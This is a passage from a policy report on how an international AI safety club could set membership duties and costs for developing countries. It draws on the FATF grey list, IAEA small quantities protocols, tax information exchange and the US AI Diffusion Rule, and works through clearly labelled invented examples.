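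*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report that Zeng co-led, cites the index for the statistic that only 6 of the 40 countries had signed all five key international declarations on AI safety. The index's table lists the six as the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. But only two of the five items, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the Seoul ministerial statement of 2024, are declarations about AI safety in general. Two others concern military AI, and the fifth is attendance at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which required no signature.

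The count therefore measures diplomatic activity better than capacity. Germany and the Netherlands missed the top group only because they were not at that meeting. The fifteen countries with none of the five include Norway, Sweden and Denmark as well as Peru and South Africa. Denmark could surely afford a regulator, and as an EU member it can also rely on the European Commission's AI Office. A bigger flaw for judging who could join a club is that the sample contains one African country and no LDCs. A UN count, which the World Internet Conference also cites, is broader. Of 193 member states, 7 had taken part in all seven of the major AI governance initiatives counted, while 118, mostly developing countries, had taken part in none.

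Schwab and colleagues examined evidence closer to what a club's assessors would look at. They read the legal texts of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that matter in AI but host no frontier developer, and recorded whether each had rules on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas by July 2026, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on what they found. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

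If a club applied its comparable-regime condition strictly, most of these fairly advanced economies would fail it too. Founders would face pressure to lower the standard or apply it leniently to their allies. A rich ally could at least close the gap within a few years if it chose to. The danger for poor countries is that assessors would accept an allied government's plans but require results from everyone else.

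A country may also have a good law but no one to enforce it. According to Schwab and colleagues, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties on AI providers. But *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes Nigeria's enforcement as weak and Kenya as short of people who could regulate AI. The proposed International AI Organization would check laws and enforcement separately, so both countries might pass the check on their laws but fail the one on enforcement.

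Larger economies have trouble too. Mexico's senators have introduced more than 60 AI bills without passing a dedicated law. South Africa published a draft policy in April 2026 that proposed a national council, an ethics committee, a regulator, an ombudsman, a safety institute and an insurance fund. The government quickly withdrew it because it cited sources that an AI system had made up. Cai and Guan doubt that South Africa had the money or staff for all those bodies.

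Governments could spend less on regulators by extending the work of agencies they already have. About four in five of the bodies that Schwab and colleagues found working on general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology, so governments were already doing this. A small state could give the job to its telecoms or data protection authority and avoid paying for a new building, board and payroll system, but it would still have to hire or train people who understood AI.

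### How far apart developing countries are

Cai and Guan sort the Global South into four types according to what governments can do and what they want from AI. They first look at hard indicators, such as data centres, investment, skilled staff and regulatory bodies, and require evidence from at least two or three of these categories. Then they read strategies, budgets and international partnerships to identify each government's priorities. Finally, they check the two sets of evidence against each other and allow a country to fit different types on different issues.

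*Sovereignty-shaping* states, including India and Brazil, have enough industry and diplomatic weight to promote their own rules. *Rule-balancing* states, mainly in Southeast Asia, have moderate capacity and coordinate through flexible regional guidelines. Most African countries are *development-first*. They have limited capacity and want AI mainly for farming, health and schools. *External-embedding* states, which include Pacific and Caribbean islands and some other countries, depend on rules and technology from abroad.

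| Country | Type | Government AI readiness rank, 2025 | Data centres | First national AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Sovereignty-shaping | 22 | 214 | 2021 |
| India | Sovereignty-shaping | 27 | 296 | 2018 |
| Kenya | Development-first | 68 | 19 | 2025 |
| Rwanda | Development-first | 74 | 3 | 2023 |
| Fiji | External-embedding | 108 | No figure | None |
| Most Pacific islands | External-embedding | 120 or lower | No figure | No figure |

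The ranks come from the consultancy Oxford Insights, which rates 195 governments. They measure general readiness for AI, including the technology sector and data, so a high rank does not prove that anyone there can test a model. The data centre counts do not reflect size, and one large site can hold more chips than fifty small ones.

The types depend on judgement. Uruguay ranks 55th for readiness, above South Africa and Mexico, yet Cai and Guan class it as an external-embedding state because it has little computing power or industry. They examined about 22 countries and regions out of more than 150 economies and relied partly on estimates. They call their classification a snapshot of around 2025.

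The gap between the countries at either end of the table is still too large to be explained by the method. India has hundreds of data centres to inspect, but it also has an AI industry it can tax and universities that train thousands of engineers. Fiji uses AI mainly for disaster warnings, climate adaptation and public health, largely with outside support, and has not yet written a national AI strategy. If a club set the same terms for all developing countries, those terms would be too demanding for Fiji or too lenient for India.

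### An illustrative example

Two imaginary countries show how these costs affect the decision to join. The small deployer state has a million people, an economy of $6 billion and almost no data centres. The compute host is a middle-income country with 50 million people, an economy of $400 billion and several large data centres. All the amounts below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year, with one-off costs spread over ten years.

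| Part of the accession cost | Small deployer state | Compute host |
|---|---|---|
| One-off spending on laws and equipment | 0.4 | 3 |
| Regulator's staff | 0.9 | 6 |
| Testing | 0.8 | 10 |
| Data centre inspection | 0.1 | 12 |
| Upkeep of information security | 0.3 | 8 |
| Compliance by local firms | 0.6 | 25 |
| Standards meetings | 0.3 | 1 |
| Lost policy freedom | 0.6 | 15 |
| **Total (C)** | **4.0** | **80** |

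The compute host pays twenty times as much as the deployer state, but this is a smaller share of its economy (0.02%, compared with 0.07%).

A state joins if membership leaves it at least as well off as staying out would (G + S − C ≥ −P). Suppose membership brings the deployer state better models worth $1 million a year but costs it $4 million a year, and the club offers no support. As a member, the state is $3 million a year worse off than before the club existed (1 + 0 − 4 = −3).

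If the club only bans imports of AI products from non-members, the deployer state stays out, because it exports so few that the ban costs it perhaps $0.5 million a year. If the club also cuts off the foreign models that the state's banks and hospitals already use, staying out costs $6 million a year. The state then joins, although membership still leaves it $3 million a year worse off than it was originally. The founders could have got its signature without any threat by paying it $3 million a year, which would have left it no worse off than before.

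Suppose certification lets the compute host buy chips it could not buy before, worth $120 million a year. After the $80 million annual cost of membership, it gains $40 million a year, so it would join even if the club did not penalize outsiders. But if it is certified and still cannot get the new chips, it is $80 million a year worse off than before the club existed. It would still have to stay if leaving meant losing access to the chips it could buy before the club, which might cost it $300 million a year.

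Both calculations assume that an application succeeds. Suppose the deployer state would waste $10 million on a failed attempt. If exclusion costs it $6 million a year, membership leaves it $3 million a year better off than staying out, or $30 million over ten years. Applying is then worthwhile if the chance of success is at least 25%. If exclusion cost $4 million a year, the state would need a 50% chance. A harsher penalty would therefore attract more applicants that are likely to fail.

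## What failing a certification costs: the money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, tests national regulation against them, and publishes the names of countries that fall short. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to these standards, although only about 40 are members. Trager and colleagues used FATF as one of the models for their International AI Organization.

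FATF's grey list, the milder of its two lists, carries almost no official penalty. Yet when a country is added to it, money coming in from abroad falls by more than 1% of quarterly GDP, according to the most careful estimate. A state that failed an AI certification might likewise lose more than the club's rules took from it, depending on how private companies reacted.

### From evaluation to listing

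FATF and nine regional bodies evaluate countries in rounds that last several years. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), describes the procedure. About five experts, mostly officials from other countries, study the country's rules and spend around ten working days there. They then go through a draft report with its government, and at least 27 weeks pass before FATF's members discuss the result.

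The report contains two sets of grades. The experts grade technical compliance by comparing the country's laws and institutions with FATF's 40 Recommendations, which include a duty on banks to identify their customers. They grade effectiveness, which FATF has assessed since 2013, on 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities prosecute money launderers. A country with an excellent banking law but no investigators would do well on compliance and badly on effectiveness. The newest round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, gives effectiveness more weight.

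*Economic Consequences of FATF Greylisting* (Morris, Howell and de Koker, 2021), a study from La Trobe University in Australia, sets out the thresholds at the time. A country came under review if it got poor grades on at least 20 of the 40 Recommendations or the lowest grade on at least six of the 11 outcomes. It then had a year to fix the problems. If it made too little progress, FATF drew up an action plan with it and asked its political leaders for a commitment. A country that gave this commitment could still go on the grey list, officially called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring".

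The black list is for countries that refuse to cooperate or make too little progress. It lists three countries. FATF wants other countries to take countermeasures against two of them, Iran and North Korea, and to make extra checks on business with the third, Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

To leave the grey list, a country has to complete all or nearly all of its action plan. Inspectors then visit to confirm that the reforms are under way and that the country can sustain them. Such visits are hard to arrange during a war, and Syria and Yemen have been on the list since 2010. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (June 2026) warned that FATF's descriptions of Syria and Haiti might be out of date because FATF had deferred their reports.

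### Three studies of the cost

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), found the largest effect. To separate the effect of a listing from other things that move capital, such as American interest rates and a country's credit rating, they started with 2,842 possible control variables. They narrowed these down with lasso, a statistical method that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran lasso once to find which variables predict capital inflows and again to find which predict a listing. Finally, they used an ordinary regression to estimate how inflows differed in the quarters around a listing, holding constant every variable that either run had picked.

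Lagarda and Verastegui used the same method on newer data and checked the results with a more flexible method. Both methods measure the average change over the quarters around a listing. Lagarda and Verastegui also measured the sudden drop at publication by comparing each country shortly before and shortly after. FATF publishes its lists only in February, June and October, so a seasonal pattern could have produced a false drop. To rule this out, they moved the listings to other FATF publication dates 500 times, and the drop disappeared.

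Morris and colleagues looked at aid, lending, growth and bank losses as well as investment. They divided the listings into three phases. Until 2007, FATF hinted that the countries it named could face economic isolation. From 2008 to 2015 it began to agree action plans with them, and from 2016 it put only countries with such a plan on the grey list.

| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold | 81 countries, 28 of them listed; quarterly, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows down 7.6% of GDP |
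| Lagarda and Verastegui, average around listing | 86 countries, 45 of them listed; quarterly, 2000–2024 (bank data 2010–2017) | Capital inflows down 2.3% of quarterly GDP, bank inflows down 1.8% |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, drop at publication | Same | Capital inflows down 1.4%, bank inflows down 1.25% |
| Morris and colleagues | 173 countries; annual, 2001–2019 | Lower aid and growth after 2008, no link to foreign direct investment in any phase |

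The IDB figures in the table come from the more flexible method and measure the drop at publication. Across all the IDB paper's methods, estimates range from 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. When a country leaves the list, inflows recover only 40 to 70% of the original drop.

### Why the estimates differ

Kida and Paetzold measured flows against the GDP of a single quarter, not a full year, so the IMF's 7.6% seems to be in the same unit as the IDB's figure. The imaginary deployer state has an economy of $6 billion a year, or $1.5 billion a quarter. It would lose $114 million of inflows in a quarter under the IMF estimate and $34 million under the IDB average.

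How long the loss lasts matters as much as its size. Lagarda and Verastegui put the total annual impact at about 1% of GDP, counting both lower inflows and higher outflows. They in effect divide the quarterly figures by four, which treats the disruption as lasting one quarter. If it lasted a year, the annual loss would be four times as large. Kida and Paetzold's data show inflows recovering soon after the initial fall, which suggests a short disruption. In the IDB study, recovery is incomplete even after a country leaves the list, which suggests a longer one.

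The two estimates use the same units, so the IMF's really is about three times the IDB's. Part of the difference comes from the period studied, which for the IMF estimate is the three quarters before and after each listing. With only one quarter on each side, the IMF estimate falls to 4.8%, with a margin of error from 1.5% to 8.1%, which includes the IDB's average. The IMF paper also covers few listings, which make up about 0.7% of its observations. The mix of countries explains little of the difference, because the IDB estimate for emerging and developing economies alone is still only 2.5%, compared with 1.2% for advanced economies.

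The IDB estimates are probably the better guide, because they draw on more listings and passed more tests. But the estimates are hard for others to check, because the bank data are proprietary.

A deeper problem is that FATF lists countries because their controls are weak, and investors might avoid such countries anyway. Measuring the drop in the quarter of publication helps, because a country's controls are unlikely to collapse in that same quarter. But it misses investors who left earlier because they expected the listing. The IDB estimate for capital inflows rises from 1.4% to 1.6% when the comparison uses the first public announcement instead. The drop at publication is therefore more likely to understate the cost of failing than to overstate it. The averages over several quarters, however, may include the effects of other troubles.

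Morris and colleagues found fewer signs of harm after 2016, although aid to listed countries was still lower. They suggest that an agreed action plan reassured investors, who had also learned that countries usually get off the list. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It covers only four years, and the researchers tested dozens of relationships and reported some at a confidence level of just 60%. One result implies that growth, measured in dollars, was about 13 percentage points lower in the year a country left the list, which is far too large a difference for the list to explain. The researchers describe their findings as correlations, not effects. The IDB study still finds a cost in data that run to 2024, but it does not estimate the period after 2016 separately, so the cost may well have fallen since then.

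None of these percentages is the penalty for staying out (P) in the rule for joining a club. An inflow is mostly money that a country borrows or that foreigners invest in expectation of a return. If the $34 million would have earned the imaginary state five percentage points a year more than it paid the investors, losing the money would cost the state $1.7 million a year. The loss could be much greater if the money stopped suddenly. Kida and Paetzold warn that a vulnerable country could run short of foreign reserves and need an IMF loan.

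### Why banks do more than FATF asks

Since October 2019, FATF has stated that it does not call for enhanced checks on grey-listed countries. It only encourages its members to consider the listing when they assess risk. Many banks go further. They keep a list of risky countries in their software and typically update it when FATF publishes its own lists. A payment that used to go through automatically may then wait for an employee to review it, which makes it slower and more expensive.

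Poor countries depend heavily on correspondent banks, which handle foreign payments for other banks. A bank in Kampala may need one in New York to send and receive dollars. The New York bank will compare the cost of extra checks with what it earns from the client. If the checks cost $300,000 a year (all figures here are invented), it would keep a client that brought in $5 million and drop one that brought in $200,000. A small country can therefore lose its correspondent banks even if its own banks are no riskier than a large country's.

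Several studies support this account. Collin, Cook and Soramaki counted payment messages between banks and found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments, with no consistent change in the number they sent (reported in Kida and Paetzold). Maslen found that listed countries lost correspondent banks (cited in Lagarda and Verastegui). But if banks in a few strict countries were leading the retreat, payments from those countries should have fallen most, and Collin and colleagues found no evidence that they did.

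Some of the lost money may have been illicit, and the list is meant to stop such money. The IDB data do not distinguish legal from illegal payments, but Lagarda and Verastegui argue that a drop this large must include ordinary trade and investment. Some of the money may also move to informal dealers or cryptocurrency, where it is harder for the authorities to track. Kida and Paetzold found a slight rise in unrecorded flows around the time countries were listed, but it was too small to explain the whole decline.

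### Reform in law and in practice

Supporters of listing can point to governments that changed their laws because of it. FATF named 23 countries and territories in 2000 and 2001 and reported that all had made significant progress by the time the last one left the list in 2006. Morris and colleagues cite Sharman's finding that St Kitts and Nevis, Vanuatu and the Cook Islands complied after suffering economic damage that they blamed on a listing. Austria and Mauritius were among those that complied because they expected such damage. A finance minister can also use the threat of listing to overcome local banks' opposition to reform.

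But a country can change its laws without changing much else. According to Lagarda and Verastegui, Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues argue that listing traps developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance, in which they bear economic costs for reforms that exist mainly on paper.

The lists give some support to this. Papua New Guinea and Kuwait joined the grey list in February 2026, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), and a later notice from the department shows that Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq were added. All four had been on the list before, and FATF had removed them between 2015 and 2018 after judging that they had dealt with their problems. More than a third of the 86 countries in the IDB paper's record of listings since 2000 have been on the list at least twice. Panama, Nigeria, Myanmar and the Philippines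 have each been on it three times.

These returns to the list show that certification did not guarantee lasting capacity, but they do not prove that the first reforms were a sham. FATF began grading effectiveness only in 2013, so some countries may have passed an easier test and then failed a harder one. Governments also change, and trained investigators leave for better jobs.

The studies also leave out the most important question, whether listing reduces money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui state that their results do not show whether it does. Launderers hide what they do, so evaluators rely on signs such as investigations and convictions, which a government can increase without catching anyone important. AI regulators would have a similar problem, since nobody can count the accidents that an inspection prevented.

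### The poorest countries

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June. In October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and warned Vietnam about its slow reforms (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). Six of the remaining 18 were LDCs at the time: Angola, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen. Only two of the 18, Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands, were rich. Getting off the list took Monaco 28 months and the Democratic Republic of the Congo four years.

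Poor countries may have weaker controls, in which case an accurate test will fail more of them. But the danger also depends on how much money passes through a country, and South Sudan's banks can launder far less than those of a major financial centre.

Politics can make the imbalance worse. The EU keeps its own list of high-risk countries, and under rules from 2020 it normally adds those on FATF's grey list. EU members are exempt, which Morris and colleagues attribute more to realpolitik than to principle. Bulgaria therefore could not be added to the EU's list during its three years on FATF's. The rules also exempt least developed countries, unless they threaten the EU's financial system or are offshore financial centres.

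FATF adopted a similar idea in October 2024. It now prioritizes for review its own members, high-income countries and countries whose financial sectors hold more than $10 billion, up from $5 billion. Least developed countries don't face an active review unless FATF's members agree that they pose a significant risk, and they get two years instead of one to fix problems before such a review.

The new criteria apply to the round that began in late 2025, so they have had almost no time to affect the list. Laos and Nepal joined it in February 2025 after evaluations in the previous round. None of the four countries that joined in 2026 was an LDC, but this is weak evidence of the criteria's effect, because a country whose evaluation began in late 2025 would still have had time to fix its problems. An AI safety club could adopt the same principle from the start by first assessing the countries where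 companies train advanced models.

### Whether AI suppliers would behave like banks

A club might plan a mild penalty for a state that failed its first assessment, such as requiring it to carry out an action plan while letting it keep buying AI models. If AI companies then treated the state the way banks treat a grey-listed country, its hospitals could lose their models even though no government had ordered it.

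Nobody knows whether AI companies would leave a country that failed certification. Banks have strong reasons to be cautious, because regulators can fine them heavily for handling criminal money and a small country's payments earn them little. An AI company that already runs its model online can serve another small country at little extra cost. It may also face no penalty if a customer there misuses the model, in which case it would have little reason to leave.

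The club's own rules could change that. If they made suppliers liable for misuse in uncertified states, or required a separate check of every customer there, a company might decide that a country with a few thousand paying users was not worth serving. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have even more reason for caution, because a government could punish them for supplying equipment later used to train a dangerous model. A few large companies supply most of the best models and chips, so one company's decision could greatly affect a small country.

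AI access might return faster than banking did, because a company can reopen an online account in a day, while a bank may need months to rebuild a correspondent relationship. But a hospital that moved its records to a Chinese model during the interruption might not want to move them back.

FATF's experience also suggests that telling companies that a listing requires no extra checks may not be enough. FATF has done this since 2019, but no study has measured whether banks changed their behaviour as a result. A club could go further by protecting suppliers from liability while a state carries out its action plan. It could also keep a first failure confidential for a fixed period, much as FATF gives countries time to improve before naming them. Suppliers would then have no announcement to react to, but they might keep selling to a country whose regulator could not stop a dangerous use.

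## Matching obligations to a state's role in AI

An AI safety club could follow the example of FATF, which has recently focused on countries with large financial sectors, by giving each state only the duties that match the AI activity on its territory. A country whose hospitals use a foreign chatbot would need an official to pass on reports of the chatbot's failures, but not a laboratory for testing frontier models.

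A club that matched obligations to each state's role in AI would be much cheaper for most developing countries to join. But companies could move their riskiest work to the countries with the lightest obligations.

### Why income is the wrong test

International agreements often set lighter obligations for poor countries. The Kyoto Protocol limited emissions only for states on a list of industrialised countries that negotiators had drawn up in 1992. By about 2007 China emitted more carbon dioxide than any other country, but it still had no limit because it was not on the list.

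Income would also be a poor guide to danger from AI. India was a lower-middle-income country in the World Bank's 2025 classification, but it has nearly 300 data centres and a large AI industry. The Bahamas is a high-income country with few data centres and little AI industry. A club that set duties by income would demand more of the Bahamas than of India.

Income still matters in deciding who pays. A thief can copy a model from a badly guarded data centre in any country, so a poor host country needs the same security as a rich one and may need help paying for it.

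### The duties of each role

If a country with no AI developers, large training runs or big data centres adopted the licensing system that Trager and colleagues sketched, the rules would apply to no one there. Under role-based duties, it would need to introduce licensing only once it had developers, training runs or data centres to license.

| Role | What puts a state in it | What the state must do |
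|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Joining the club | Name a contact point, report serious incidents, act on other members' warnings, and announce any planned data centre or training run above the thresholds |
| Compute host | A permit for a data centre above the size threshold | Also keep records of advanced chips, make operators check their customers, and enforce security rules |
| Frontier developer | A local company's plan for a training run above the computing threshold | Also license the company and the run, have the model tested, and make the company protect it from theft |

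A state whose companies train models at home would have both the host's and the developer's duties.

Most of the developer's duties start before training. In the 2023 proposal, a company tells its regulator in advance what data and hardware it will use, and the regulator can later check that the run took place on that hardware. Data centre operators account for every advanced chip they buy, refuse to serve unlicensed developers, and report customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes. Many operators are large cloud companies with compliance departments, so a poor country hosting them would mainly have to check their work.

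A deployer state could run its contact point through agencies it already has. Schwab and colleagues found that most countries in their sample send AI incident reports through channels built for other purposes. But the rules they mapped generally have no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report, and do not require near-miss reports. If five hospitals on five islands each see the same model make one strange error, nobody may notice the pattern. A club could ask its contact points to share minor incidents too, which would cost little.

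Lighter duties would lower the cost of membership for the imaginary small deployer state, which gained $1 million a year from membership and paid $4 million. If it no longer had to test models or inspect data centres, and spent half as much on law, staff, security and compliance by local firms, its accession cost would fall to $2 million a year. It would still be $1 million a year worse off than before the club, but the founders could cover that loss with a third of the support they would otherwise have needed.

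### Where to set the thresholds

The 2023 proposal suggested licences for training runs above 10^24 operations (individual calculations) and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Both thresholds are now outdated. The first was low even then, since GPT-4, released that March, had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times as many. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the GPT-4 figure and describes 10^26 operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

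Current laws set different thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. Most countries have no threshold, and three-quarters of the binding instruments that Schwab and colleagues mapped do not define general-purpose AI.

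The threshold for hosts should depend on the threshold for developers. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training.

| Training threshold | Time 1,000 chips would need | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 29 days | 290 |
| 10^25 operations | 290 days | 2,900 |
| 10^26 operations | 8 years | 29,000 |

In 2023 the training and data-centre thresholds were consistent, because a data centre with 1,000 chips could cross the training threshold in a month. If a club now set the training threshold at 10^26 but kept the old data-centre threshold, it would classify countries that could not realistically train a frontier model as host states.

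The host threshold may still need to be fairly low, because a developer could split a training run between several data centres to stay under it, and running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one. A club could require chip records from sites with about 1,000 chips or more, and require customer checks and inspections only at much larger sites. Measuring total computing power, an option that Trager and colleagues mention, would also be better than counting chips, because 1,000 of next year's chips may do the work of several thousand old ones.

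Whether the training threshold should rise or fall is less clear. Belfield expects it to rise so that it keeps covering only a few developers. But as algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to build a model with the same dangerous abilities, which is a reason to lower it. A lower threshold would class more middle-income countries as frontier developer states, which have the most expensive duties. Governments use computing power as a stand-in for danger because they can measure it before training, whereas they often learn what a model can do only afterwards. A club could therefore let regulators exempt a model from some duties once tests show it is harmless.

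### How nuclear inspectors treat states with little to inspect

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Most states have very little of this material. Since the 1970s, such a state has been able to sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed inspection procedures. The limits on what the state may hold include one kilogram of plutonium and ten tonnes of natural uranium. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb would take about eight kilograms of plutonium.

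Under the original protocol, a state could hold small amounts of nuclear material without reporting them, and the agency could not inspect the state, so nobody could check that it qualified. By 2005 the protocol was in force in 76 states, according to the IAEA. That year the agency's board concluded that the protocol was "a weakness of the safeguards system", as the Arms Control Association reports. The board considered two remedies and chose to rewrite the protocol.

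The new text, in the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), requires a state to report all its nuclear material at the start and restores the agency's right to inspect. It also ends the light treatment sooner. Under the old text, a state could keep its protocol until it put nuclear material into a facility, by which time it might have finished building a reactor. Now the protocol stops applying once the state decides to build one, or earlier if its material exceeds the limits. Until then, a single annual report can cover most of what the state has to declare.

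About half the states with safeguards agreements have light duties under a small quantities protocol. On 30 June 2025, 99 of the 191 states had one in operation, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Of the 99, 86 had the new text and 13 still had the old one, down from 18 a year earlier.

Updating the protocols has taken this long because the board could not change those already in force, so each state had to agree to the new text in an exchange of letters. The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about whether the states that have not updated are keeping their promises. In June 2026, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) still urged them to update.

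The delay mattered in the case of Saudi Arabia, whose protocol the board approved in June 2005, three months before the change. The country then started building its first research reactor and kept the old text until 2024. An AI safety club could avoid this problem by requiring members to agree from the start that later changes to the thresholds and duties will bind them.

The IAEA also varies how closely it inspects the states outside the protocol. For a growing number of them, it estimates how long each would need to make material for a weapon by each possible route. It gives more attention to routes that would take at most two years than to those that would take at least five. A club could similarly estimate how quickly a country could assemble the computing power for a frontier training run.

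But the answer for AI may be a few months. The company xAI installed about 100,000 chips in Memphis in roughly four months in 2024, while a reactor usually takes years to build. A stolen model can also be sent across a border over the internet, unlike uranium. And the nuclear system is a bad example of how to treat the most powerful states, because the five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. An AI safety club that copied this would exempt the countries where companies train the most dangerous models from mandatory inspections.

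### Tax authorities and the countries without a financial centre

Tax authorities faced a similar choice in 2014, when they agreed to exchange information about bank accounts automatically. Under their common standard, a Swiss bank that holds an account for a French resident reports it to the Swiss authorities, who send the details to France once a year. The Global Forum, the body that oversees the standard, asked its members to begin in 2017 or 2018, but exempted developing countries without a financial centre from that deadline.

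The exception was based on risk. A tax evader has little reason to hide money in a Malawian bank, so letting Malawi wait did little harm to the system. Poor jurisdictions with large offshore banking industries did not get the exception. The Global Forum has also asked other countries to join when their financial sectors made them important to the system.

By 2024, more than 100 of the forum's roughly 170 members were exchanging information. Some developing countries, including Nigeria and Kenya, had chosen their own start dates, while dozens of others had still not set one.

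Countries that waited missed out on account data, because a country normally has to be able to send such data, and keep what it receives confidential, before it gets any. Malawi's tax authority therefore receives nothing this way about its citizens' accounts in Zurich. A club could make the same mistake if it excused deployer states from most duties but also withheld safety warnings and test results from them. They need that information most, because they depend on models they cannot test themselves.

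The United States, which has one of the world's largest financial centres, never adopted the standard, so people can still hide money there however well small countries comply. Light duties for the weakest members leave a much smaller gap than the absence of a major host. An AI safety club without the United States or China would have the same problem.

### Tiers based on alliances: the AI Diffusion Rule

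The US government tried a different way of sorting countries in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule required licences for exports of advanced chips worldwide and put new controls on closed AI model weights, the files that contain a trained model (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and about two dozen other countries under US arms embargoes could buy hardly any. Every other country got a national limit equivalent to about 50,000 leading chips up to 2027, with some exceptions.

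Initial access to chips depended on a country's friendship with the United States, but good security also counted. Spain was in the top group and Portugal in the middle one, so a Portuguese operator began with less access than a Spanish one even if its security was better. One aim of the rules was to give access to companies and countries that accepted certain safeguards, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). A company in the middle group could get more chips by meeting security standards, and its government could raise the national limit through an agreement with Washington.

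In May 2025, four months after issuing it and two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. Older restrictions on China remained in force. A year later, guidance from BIS (2026) still referred to a policy of non-enforcement, so a company planning a data centre in Kenya had to deal with a rule that was still law but not enforced.

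Duties based on a state's role in AI would give a country outside the US alliance system a clearer way to earn access to chips, provided that members actually sold them to states that met the conditions. An official in Nairobi can count chips and inspect a data centre, but can do little about alliances, which change with governments.

### Would light duties create havens?

Companies already move computing to places with fewer restrictions. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, mainly because of the electricity they use, developers turned to the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor. Capacity there grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to well over 1,000 by 2024, counting sites planned or under construction. Cheap land and power also attracted developers, but Johor shows how fast a country can become an important host.

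Most countries are far from that point. Cai and Guan cite the website Data Center Map, which counted 4,438 data centres in the United States, about 500 each in Germany and the United Kingdom, around 369 in China and about 260 in all of Africa. The counts cover data centres of every kind, and the Chinese figure looks too low to be complete. AI computing is even more concentrated. Oxford researchers found in 2025 that only about thirty countries had data centres offering advanced AI chips to the public through the cloud. More than 150 countries therefore probably host little that a developer could use, so they could start as deployers.

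If a developer built a large data centre in a country with lighter duties, that country would become a host and its duties would increase. It would become a haven from the stricter rules only if nobody noticed the change or the government ignored it. A large site should be fairly easy to notice because it needs a power connection and thousands of chips, which come from very few suppliers. The club could compare each country's chip records with the suppliers' sales, so it would not have to rely on a poor country's inspectors alone. Smugglers could still evade this check.

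Renting is harder to deal with, because a company can use chips in another country without owning them or sending anyone there. Since 2023, US controls have required licences for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips end up, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. BIS restated the requirement in May 2026 amid questions about whether Chinese AI companies operating in countries like Malaysia had obtained such chips (Quartz, 2026). But a Chinese company could get around this requirement by renting computing from someone else's data centre.

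This weakness is a strong reason to make customer checks a central duty of hosts. A register of chips in Johor would show where they are but not who is using them. The United States already asks for such checks on some chip sales to China. Since January 2026 it has considered these sales case by case, on conditions that include knowing the customer and preventing unauthorised remote use, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

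The US licence requirement also shows why it matters who defines a haven. It depends on where the company receiving the chips, or its parent, has its headquarters, so a Chinese company in Malaysia needs a licence that an American one there may not, even if the Chinese company is more careful. A host could suddenly lose business without having done anything unsafe. Malaysia has tried to keep some control of its own by requiring permits, since July 2025, for the export and transit of advanced American chips. Under role-based duties, it could also keep a Chinese customer whose developer held a valid licence, though the United States might still refuse to supply the chips.

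Unclear rules create another risk for hosts. The May 2026 guidance lets "bona fide" data centre operators keep using chips they already have, but Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the guidance does not define the term. An operator in Johor therefore cannot tell from the guidance whether it qualifies. A club should define its thresholds and customer checks precisely enough for a host to know in advance whether it is complying.

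Role-based duties leave one gap. A thief could run a stolen model in a deployer state on a few dozen chips, far below any sensible threshold. Someone there could also remove the safeguards from a model with published weights. Stricter duties for the deployer state would do little about either, because five inspectors are unlikely to find a few dozen chips in an office building. Preventing the theft, or testing the model before its weights are published, would protect better, and both are duties of the developer's state.

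### Three invented countries

Alder is a middle-income country where a company plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in its own data centre. Birch is a rich island whose banks and hospitals use foreign models. Cedar is a poor country with cheap hydropower and a research centre that has 600 chips. Suppose the club sets its thresholds at 10^26 operations for a training run and 10,000 chips for a data centre, and asks for chip records starting at 1,000 chips.

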